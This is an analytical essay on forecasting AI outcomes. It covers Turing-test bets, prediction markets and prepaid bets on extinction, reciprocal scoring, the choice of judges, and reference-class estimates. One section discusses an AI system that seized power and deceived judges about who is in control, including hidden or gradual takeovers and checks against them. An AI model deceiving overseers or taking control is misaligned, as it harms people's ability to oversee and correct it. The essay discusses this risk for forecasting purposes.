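A computer that imitated a person perfectly could easily fail. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart, and each ranked them at random and named the lowest-ranked one as the machine, the computer would have a 9 in 16 chance (about 56%) of passing both tests in a trial. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. In a three-trial session, its chance of success would be 92% if it had to pass only one trial and 18% if it had to pass all three. The committee's choice of rule could decide the bet, so it ought to choose before anyone sees a result.

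In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet. A computer could still fail the test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. It might answer too well to seem human, or its developers might have trained it not to pose as a human. It could also pass by being good at imitation while lacking abilities that Kurzweil thought the test would demonstrate.

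### Why fix a proxy at all

The Atari game and the Turing test are proxies for something that people care about but cannot measure directly. Question writers choose proxies by guessing which abilities will arrive together. In 2020 it was reasonable to guess that a machine able to discuss its own SAT answers would also manage a 1984 video game, but the guess was wrong. By 2026, people following the weaker Metaculus question were mainly forecasting the game, which none of them cared about for its own sake.

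The alternative is to let someone judge afterwards, but recent experience is not encouraging. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester faults Marcus too, for helping to write one definition of AGI and then switching to a more demanding list from a bet. Huang sells the chips that run such systems and Marcus has spent years arguing that they fall short, so each could sincerely find that the evidence supported what he already believed.

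Fixed rules protect against this even when they are imperfect. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. A pass would have favoured Kurzweil, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it. The rules would have blocked the claim even if he had made it, because the bet called for two-hour interviews and the contest's chats lasted five minutes.

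A proxy that fails can also be informative. The long wait for AI to meet the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion is good evidence that AI does not develop skill with language and skill at video games at the same time, which many people did not know in 2020. A panel voting in 2026 on whether AI had become "weakly general" would have settled the question without revealing this.

None of this justifies relying on one proxy, or requiring four at once, since the least relevant criterion can then delay resolution after the others are met. If Metaculus had asked for a separate date for each of the four tests, forecasters could have seen early on that progress on the game was lagging behind the rest. For the same reason, forecasts of a very good outcome would be better if they gave separate probabilities for 30% growth, for a large rise in life expectancy and for people still being able to remove their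 governments. The bet also usefully lets Kurzweil and Kapor change a rule by agreement, but only if it turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to what Turing intended. A similar clause in the Metaculus question might have let its author replace the 24 rooms with the 15 that a player needs to finish the level.

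## Judging and scoring forecasts of human extinction

Hubinger's forecast, written out as a complete question, has an outcome, a deadline and a causal rule, but no judge. If everyone is dead on 30 September 2036, nobody will be left to resolve the question, collect a prize or gain a reputation for accuracy. Forecasts for 2100 have a further problem, because most of the adults who make them will be dead by then even if no catastrophe occurs.

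### Why a market price says little

A prediction market sells "yes" contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and "no" contracts that pay $1 if it doesn't. If "yes" trades at 30 cents before an election, people read that as a 30% probability, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying.

Market prices are not reliable estimates of extinction risk. Suppose "no" trades at 97 cents in a market on human extinction by the end of 2100, which looks like a 3% risk. A correct buyer earns 3 cents on 97, or about 3% in total over 74 years. The same 97 cents in an account paying 2% a year would grow to about $4.20. Even someone certain that humanity will survive should therefore pay no more than 23 cents for "no". The problem is worse for "yes" contracts, which pay only when their owners are dead, so expecting extinction gives no one a financial reason to buy them.

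So if "no" trades between 23 cents and a dollar, nobody who plans to hold a contract to the end gains by buying either side. Some traders might buy "yes" to resell after the next alarming headline, but the price would then reflect expected headlines rather than the risk of extinction. Paying interest on the stakes would not solve the problem. "No" would become a good buy at 97 cents, but "yes" would still be worthless, so the price would drift towards implying zero risk whatever traders believed.

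The possibility of extinction also distorts the prices of contracts on related events. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives a toy example of a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1, a 33% chance of paying nothing and a 17% chance of returning the stake. The refund represents extinction, because losing the stake makes no difference to a trader who is dead. The contract is worth 60 cents, although the event has only a 50% chance of happening, because the price in effect gives the event's probability if humanity survives.

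Metaculus has no betting. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, apparently speaking for the site, says that forecasters build up a track record and that the site encourages them to give their true beliefs where extinction would bias the incentives. But a forecaster who cared only about the track record would enter the lowest probability the site accepts, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to see the bad score. The forecasters behind the site's 1% forecast for extinction by 2100 may well be sincere, but the scoring gives them no incentive to be.

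Manifold, which uses play money, once had a question on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 and a second version that cancels all bets in 2027. An old list of related questions beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* shows the first at 7% and the second at 12%. Traders could not profit in the second version by betting "no" and waiting for humanity to survive, so they had less reason to push the price down. That may explain the gap, though the two versions may just have attracted different traders.

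### How little survival teaches

Survival can at least be observed, but it is weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If the decade passes without extinction, the first gave that result a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so it favours the first by a ratio of 1.1 to 1. An observer who initially thought both equally likely to be right should now give the first a 52% chance of being right and the second 48%.

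Against a forecaster who said 50%, the ratio is 0.99 to 0.50, or about two to one. That moves the same observer from 50% to 66%, a real change but far from a refutation. If the forecasters repeated their numbers every decade, five safe decades would be enough to favour 1% over 50% by more than twenty to one. Favouring 1% over 10% that strongly would take 32 safe decades.

Extinction would be much stronger evidence than survival, favouring a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance over one who gave it 1% by ten to one, but nobody would be alive to learn from it. Several people have therefore proposed ways to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome, or without observing it at all.

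### Paying the pessimist first

An optimist and a pessimist can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms, which cover several awkward cases. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if someone who controlled an AI system deliberately used it to end the world. Yudkowsky wins if no such humans remain and an AI outside human control is spending most of the resources humanity could have had on things of little value. An agreed third party decides unclear cases. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heirs if they inherit more than $200 from him.

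Without interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. But he has the use of the money for 13 years. If he can earn a yearly return of r above inflation, the $100 grows to 100 × (1 + r)^n after n years, while his expected repayment is 200 × (1 − P), where P is his probability of doom. Setting the two equal gives the break-even probability:

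P = 1 − (1 + r)^n / 2

The same formula applies to two later bets with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet in which an optimist gave PauseAI €10,000 in 2024, in return for €20,000 plus inflation if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500 plus inflation in 2030.

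| Bet | Years to run | Break-even with no interest | At 2% above inflation | At 5% above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Colbourn and an optimist, 2024 | just under 4 | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | under 4 | 50% | 46% | about 40% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, Yudkowsky could double the money by investing it, so the break-even probability for the first bet falls to zero. Caplan therefore regards the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. The shorter bets depend much less on interest rates.

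Each bet shows, at most, that the two people's probability estimates are on opposite sides of the break-even point. The optimist in the 2024 bet puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, but the same bet would have looked attractive to someone who put the total risk at 20%. Only a series of bets at different odds would narrow the range of estimates each person might hold.

A prepaid bet is in effect a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends, but the same is true of any loan. Doubling the money in under four years means paying interest of at least 19% a year above inflation, so a convinced pessimist would do better to try a bank first. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, someone replies that the only loans available to them are backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest that might rise above 15%, which is still cheaper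 than the bet. Another comment discusses the bet's value as a signal, which suggests that publicity is part of the appeal. Yudkowsky also had an unusual motive for his bet with Caplan. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky hoped to save the world by exploiting Caplan's perfect betting record.

The optimist must also trust the pessimist to have the money years later, even though the pessimist may have expected no later chance to spend it. That probably keeps the stakes small. Caplan says he has never met anyone who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and takes this as a sign that pessimists don't take their own view seriously. This is weak evidence, because a person with a 30% P(doom) still expects a 70% chance of having to repay. Low savings would be no better as a test. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that most people who fail to save for retirement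 simply don't plan ahead.

In Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes trading tickets to shelters that could protect people from a disaster, because the tickets would keep their value until shortly before the end. If traders came to expect a catastrophe, the price of a ticket would rise while its owner could still use the money. But the price would also depend on interest rates, general wealth, the supply of places, and the risks of arriving late or being turned away. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore proposes trading shelter tickets against tickets to holiday resorts, whose prices respond to interest rates and wealth in much the same way.

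This could work reasonably well for nuclear war. It is much less promising for AI, because a system able to kill everyone could presumably find the shelters, and a ticket to a useless shelter is worth nothing however likely the disaster. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* objects more broadly that people are irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct this.

### Asking experts in 2100

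Isaac King, who has criticized the term P(doom), has a question on Manifold that will resolve according to a poll of experts in 2100. King, or whoever is then in charge, will ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any other experts, including superintelligences, what probability it was correct in 2023 to give to AI leaving humanity extinct, or worse off than extinct, by 2075. A forecaster who said 20% could be judged right even if everyone survived, much as historians can argue today that the Cuban missile crisis carried a serious risk of nuclear war.

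Experts in 2100 can judge what the probability of extinction was in 2023 only if humanity survives, and this biases their answers downward. Suppose the evidence in 2023 equally supported two possibilities: AI was very dangerous, with a 90% chance of killing everyone, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. The correct probability in 2023 was then about 45%. But humanity survives 99% of the time if AI is fairly safe and only 10% of the time if it is dangerous, so AI was fairly safe in about 91% of the surviving worlds. If the experts know which possibility was true and answer accordingly, their average answer across those worlds will be about 9%. A trader who can be paid only in those worlds should also forecast 9%.

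The experts could avoid this by setting aside everything they had learned since 2023. Hindsight makes that difficult, and the poll would need to specify which evidence they may use. Traders would also have to wait more than seventy years to be paid, losing interest on their money as they would in an ordinary market.

### Predicting other good forecasters

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against those of other skilled forecasters instead of the outcome, so the organisers can pay prizes immediately. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong track records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. If everyone expects the other team to work hard to find the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

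That outcome is not guaranteed. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win only if they agree. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, search the web for a minute and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that the others know somebody does, and that all three expect hard work to lead to the same answer.

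They also discuss why a forecaster might not report their true belief. Forecasters have a reason to copy the other team's bias if they think it has one, and to ignore any private information they hold. Large teams make private information less common. If each of fifty people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers need to keep the teams anonymous.

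To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new Covid cases in India. They offered one group prizes for accuracy under the Brier score, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group a lottery unrelated to accuracy. They measured each person's error against the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better. The median error was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but still beat the control group.

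In the summer of 2020 they had also asked two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. No later event could settle most of these questions. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total Covid deaths, which could be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, but the true figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. So two independent teams can agree closely and both be badly wrong. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

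The public experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but much weaker evidence that it would produce accurate forecasts of extinction. This is because anyone who looks up the oil price will come close to the same answer, and there is no such figure to look up for AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament moved neither side much. The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer evidently did not hold there.

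That tournament used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that participants gave their own probabilities and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Only their predictions of the two groups' probabilities earned a reciprocal score, so participants could give any probability of their own without lowering that score.

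The best predictors gave lower probabilities of AI causing human extinction by 2100 than their colleagues did. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The gap was larger among AI experts, at 0.24% against 3%, though their top fifth had only five people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the same pattern for every source of risk, including nuclear war and pandemics.

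Predicting other people's forecasts well may not be a sign of understanding their arguments or seeing the risk more accurately. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which by itself would give high scores to anyone whose views were close to the median. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, but that error about their colleagues' views doesn't show that they misjudged AI.

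Reciprocal scoring would not correct an error that all forecasters share. In an interview published as Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. If a question's format raised everyone's answer tenfold, reciprocal scoring would reward people for predicting the inflated answer.

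### A later trader in place of the truth

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) turn the same idea into a market in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Traders arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with their own information and reports a new probability. After every report, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, it uses the last trader's probability in place of the true outcome and pays earlier traders according to how far they moved the forecast towards that probability.

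If the forecast stood at p before a trader changed it to q, and the last trader says r, the payment is proportional to

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a trader raises the forecast probability of extinction from 10% to 20%. The formula gives that trader a gain of 0.085 if the last trader says 25%, and a loss of 0.037 if the last trader says 10%.

The last few traders receive a flat fee, because paying them by the formula would tempt them to mislead the traders after them. Someone who moved the forecast to 60% just before the end might also raise the final answer. Earlier traders are less able to do this, because later traders bring enough information to outweigh a false report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each trader does best by being honest if all the others are.

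The method makes the demanding assumptions that traders are rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and hold separate pieces of information that are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. People who disagree about AI extinction often do so because their prior beliefs differ, and many of them have read the same few books and essays. The last trader may then know more than the first about what the others think, but no more about extinction.

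Honesty is also not the only stable outcome, because all the traders could repeat the same number regardless of what they knew. Srinivasan and colleagues answer that this would earn them nothing, since nobody would improve on anyone else's forecast. They also say that the design's greatest need is a practical test. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which got 75% of the outcomes right. The researchers settled that market at its final prices because the replications took too long. This did not test a self-resolving market, because the traders had expected the real results to settle their bets.

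If the assumptions hold, honest traders bring real information into a self-resolving market, so "bubble" is too strong. The assumptions probably don't hold for questions about human extinction from AI, so the word is a fair warning there. Such a market could still be useful for collecting arguments quickly, but its price would be closer to an opinion poll than to a measurement.

### Choosing a judge when people survive

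Takeover, disempowerment and mass death would leave people who could resolve a question, so the question writer has to choose who will judge. The simplest choice is one named person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a question in the 2022 tournament asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. This is clear and easy to arrange, but it partly turns the question into a forecast of Bostrom's opinions and health. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Bryan Caplan is both a bettor and the judge. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, "according to Bryan Caplan", it is plausible that AI has brought about one of several dramatic changes by the end of 2044. Karnofsky is relying on Caplan's reputation for paying up, which few strangers could offer each other.

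A panel is less vulnerable than a single judge to one person's death or stubbornness. It should include members from both sides and a neutral member, as in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, and each member needs a backup.

Forecasts that resolve on official statistics require the least judgement. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on yes, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. At those odds, a bet on yes has a positive expected return if the probability of yes is above 20%. But no official statistic measures who controls the world. Official statistics may also become unreliable, and Yudkowsky's terms with Caplan provide for a substitute if the official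 inflation index goes "totally bogus".

Many online questions leave the decision to whoever wrote them. *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a Manifold market with a long series of sister markets running to 2048, had only a general description of human-like intelligence to go by after its creator deleted their account. A moderator, who disclosed having bet heavily on "no", suggested copying the resolution of another market based on a demanding Turing test. Some traders protested that they had bet on "no" because the original did not rely on a Turing test. The moderator then suggested asking whether AI could replace a remote worker, but others objected that such a system might still be unable to learn quickly from experience, as the description required. Cancelling the market was also unpopular, because it would take back profits traders had already made.

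The moderator behaved well, but had to write a definition after people had already bet. A question meant to last decades should name a successor to its author and include rulings on sample cases for the successor to follow. Platform staff could fill the role if the platform still exists and bars them from betting on the question.

A language model has some advantages over all of these judges. The question writer could name an openly available model, keep a copy, set its instructions permanently and publish its rulings on twenty imaginary cases before anyone makes a forecast. No human panel could promise to read the rules the same way thirty years later. But the ruling would depend on which documents someone gave the model, and an old model might misunderstand a world that had changed greatly since its training. It would also be an odd choice for questions about AI takeover, since it might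 share the faults of the systems it was judging.

### Whether a takeover would leave the judge independent

This problem could also affect human judges. An AI system that had seized power might imprison a panel of judges, but controlling the news they read or persuading them that humans were still in charge would probably be easier. King's poll has a similar weakness, because superintelligences are invited to vote on how dangerous they were.

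Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and if it happens, there is a 50% chance that the judge will be free and well informed enough to report it. The judge then has a 5% chance of ruling "yes". Forecasters who want a good score should answer 5%, even though they believe a takeover is 10% likely. A ruling of "no" would still leave a chance of just over 5% that a takeover had happened and gone unreported.

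The Caplan and Yudkowsky bet relies on appearances. If people seem to be walking around as usual and nobody definitely knows of anything like a superintelligence, the world has not ended for the purposes of the bet, even if an AI might be deceiving everyone. This rule is sensible for a $200 debt, but it cannot work for a question about takeover, which also has to cover hidden takeovers.

A writer can reduce the problem by having the panel rule every year, starting while humans are clearly in control, on facts that its members can check in person. For example, members could ask whether a court has recently ordered a company to switch off a major AI system, then visit the data centre to see whether the company obeyed. Using panels in several rival countries would help, since it would be harder to deceive them all at once. These measures would work best against a sudden seizure of power. If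 humans lost control gradually, the judges, like everyone else, might come to rely on AI systems for evidence well before any year in which they would have answered "yes".

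## Choosing reference classes, and whether any number is justified

Once a question is well worded, a forecaster usually starts from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of similar past cases called a reference class. For example, eleven events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. Raising the threshold to 10% lowers the rate to about 0.2% a year. The forecaster then adjusts the base rate for whatever makes the present case unusual. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically work in this order.

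The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that an event belongs to many reference classes, which give it different probabilities. In 2015, for instance, a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is no real problem, because probabilities are predictions made by models, and different models can give different predictions. That may be right as philosophy, but anyone who has to act on a forecast must still choose between the models.

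A carelessly chosen reference class can have the answer built into it. The textbook chapter *Base Rates and Reference Classes* gives the example of an article that put Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 election at 3%. The article placed him among candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president", a class in which everyone loses by definition.

### Events that have never happened

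If an event has not happened in any of n trials, its observed frequency is zero, but zero is rarely a sensible forecast. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before the first trial, every possible frequency between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n trials without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is

P = 1/(n + 2)

Ten trials give 1/12, or about 8%. A thousand give about 0.1%.

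The forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies the rule to Nick Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that causes human extinction. Humanity has not drawn one yet. Counting only the ten or so kinds of invention that ever looked capable of causing extinction puts the risk from the next one at 8%, while counting a thousand major inventions puts it at 0.1%.

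The estimate also depends on how time is divided into trials. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years without going extinct. If those 80 years are one trial and the next 80 are another, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of extinction in the next 80 years. If each year is a trial, the chance over the same period is 80/161, or about 50%. Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* proposes a correction to the naive use of the rule.

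Both figures are far too high for most people, and *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains why. The rule gives an event a 50% chance in the first trial. Applied year by year from the start of the nuclear age, it would have given humanity about a 1% chance of lasting 80 years. The suggested remedy is to start from a lower probability, taken from reference classes or common sense, so forecasters who use Laplace's rule still have to choose a class.

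### Precedents for AI

Past technologies are the most obvious reference class for AI, and none of them has caused human extinction. But only survivors can observe that record, and they would observe it even if each dangerous invention had carried a large risk. Earlier technologies also did not pursue goals of their own.

People who fear AI tend to compare humans facing AI with the animals that faced humans. Half of all species of large animals died out after people reached their habitats. One objection is that hunting and disease may have little to do with how AI would harm people. Another is that those animals had no part in designing humans, whereas people have at least a chance to shape AI.

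Conquest and colonisation form a reference class that is more informative about takeover and disempowerment than about extinction. Small Spanish forces overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of better weapons, local allies and disease. The conquered peoples suffered terrible losses and lost their land and self-government, but most of them did not die out. The success rate of conquest is easy to overestimate, because people remember Cortés better than the expeditions that failed.

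Sceptics often cite past predictions that humanity would be extinct by a certain date, all of which failed. This class has the same flaw as the one in the Trump article. Anyone able to check the predictions is alive, so the success rate would be zero however good the warnings had been. Warnings of disasters that leave survivors make a fairer class, and their record is mixed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the following decade, but epidemiologists who spent years warning of a pandemic were right.

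Economic transitions are more relevant to the singularity than to extinction. Farming and the Industrial Revolution each greatly accelerated growth, which makes a further acceleration more plausible, although these are only two cases. Humans kept working through both, so horses are perhaps a better comparison if AI replaces human labour. The number of horses in the United States fell from more than 20 million to about 3 million by 1960, after engines took over their work.

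### Freitas-Groff's estimates

In 2023, Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, turned several of these comparisons into numbers. The exercise covers the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, and the share of resources otherwise available to humans that it would control. For extinction over fifty years, the results were:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
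|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions that looked threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Defects in consumer products | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The ranges are wide because each class contains several possible measures. In the species class, the 50% figure is the share of large animal species that disappeared after humans arrived. But humans may not be the only "relatively superintelligent" species. If the other great apes also qualify, and none of them caused extinctions, the average for the eight species is 6.25%. Including all 450 primates lowers it to 0.1%. The product figures include the share of car models that manufacturers eventually recall (58.5%) and the chance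 that a defect in one car component kills the car's owner (about 3 in a billion).

Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys prior, a relative of Laplace's rule, to past inventions. It gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) after n trials without the event. Like Laplace's rule, it starts at 50%, but it falls about twice as fast as n grows. The fifty-year results imply that n was about 81 when every threatening invention counted separately, 9 when similar inventions counted together, and 7 under another way of identifying threats. The choice among these methods alone changes the probability tenfold.

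AI might also act much faster than a biological species. Freitas-Groff gave equal weight to two assumptions about its speed. If AI needs as many years as humans did, almost none of the extinctions would come in the first fifty. If the pace depends instead on how much computation AI has performed, fifty years would be enough for all of them.

Freitas-Groff combined the classes by giving most weight to species, then to other alleged threats, and much less to the rest. The weighted arithmetic mean was about 4%, and the geometric mean of the odds was about 0.03%. Different ways of interpreting and combining the classes gave probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

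The two averages differ more than a hundredfold because tiny estimates pull the geometric mean down much further. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.1%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest value. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* disagreed about which average to use. One saw good arguments for the geometric mean when pooling people's forecasts. Another asked what kind of bet could justify using it to average over possible worlds. That challenge seems right here, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the true risk is 10%, and a 50% chance that it is 0.001%, should bet as if the risk were 5%.

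For control of resources, the range was 5% to 60%, with means of 16% and 26%. These figures draw on the share of land that humans use, the share of assets that companies and governments hold, forecasts of automation, and the chance that a major invention transforms the world. They are not probabilities of a hostile takeover, because AI could run a large share of the economy on people's instructions. Freitas-Groff notes that this might even increase human potential. On this account, the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between the figures for extinction and those for control.

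Some of the published averages cannot be right. The figures for AI's share of the economy range from 34.3% to 69.3%, but their arithmetic mean is given as 30.5%. Correcting this error would raise the overall figure for control. The geometric mean for harm from AI systems so far is higher than the highest estimate in its class. This error matters less, because Freitas-Groff found that class uninformative about extinction and gave it little weight.

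The exercise leaves out conquest. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, including a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but decided much of this was assimilation rather than extinction. A reader later suggested other human species, whose position was closer to ours than a mammoth's was. Freitas-Groff answered that modern humans might have driven one of about 18 species extinct, probably the Neanderthals. This gives roughly 6%, close to the average for animals, but the evidence seemed too unclear to include.

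Critics complain that each side just keeps citing the reference classes it favours, which some call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. A high estimate here depends heavily on likening AI to humans and people to animals.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

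The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, that none of these numbers should guide governments. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. But they argue that when a government in a liberal democracy restricts people's freedom, it owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs, and a probability alone cannot provide one. For example, if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence.

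An inductive estimate is based on past cases. For car accidents, the choice of reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which is close enough for an insurer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past for this method to work. Nobody can learn from the extinction of the mammoths or from the Industrial Revolution whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, and those are the main uncertainties.

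A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model of how the event would happen. Scientists can partly do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would block enough sunlight to ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers estimate when machines will match the computing power of the human brain. That rests on much weaker assumptions, and it does not address loss of control at all. (Others break the risk into a series of steps, but they still have to judge the probability of each step.)

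That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the graph. Participants gave little quantitative modelling in their written reasons. They speculated, for example, that AI might cool the planet to help computers run faster, or might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

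A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't show whether their probability for an AI catastrophe is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

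This conclusion is too strong, because someone could test forecasters on rare events alone. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 500 events whose true probability was one in a million, almost certainly none of them would happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be less than 1%. Such a test would expose a general habit of exaggerating small risks. But passing it would not show that a forecaster was good at forecasting AI extinction, so the broader point about track records still holds.

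Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader thought that policies should also do good if the risk turns out to be high.

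Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, repeats that AI risk has no useful reference class. It recommends "no regret" measures such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection. Yet it also assumes that AI is similar enough to past technologies to spread through the economy in much the same way. These positions don't quite contradict each other, since history contains many cases of technologies spreading and none of human extinction. But the assumption is still a choice of reference class, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI may differ greatly from the technologies in that class. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that policymakers can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority.

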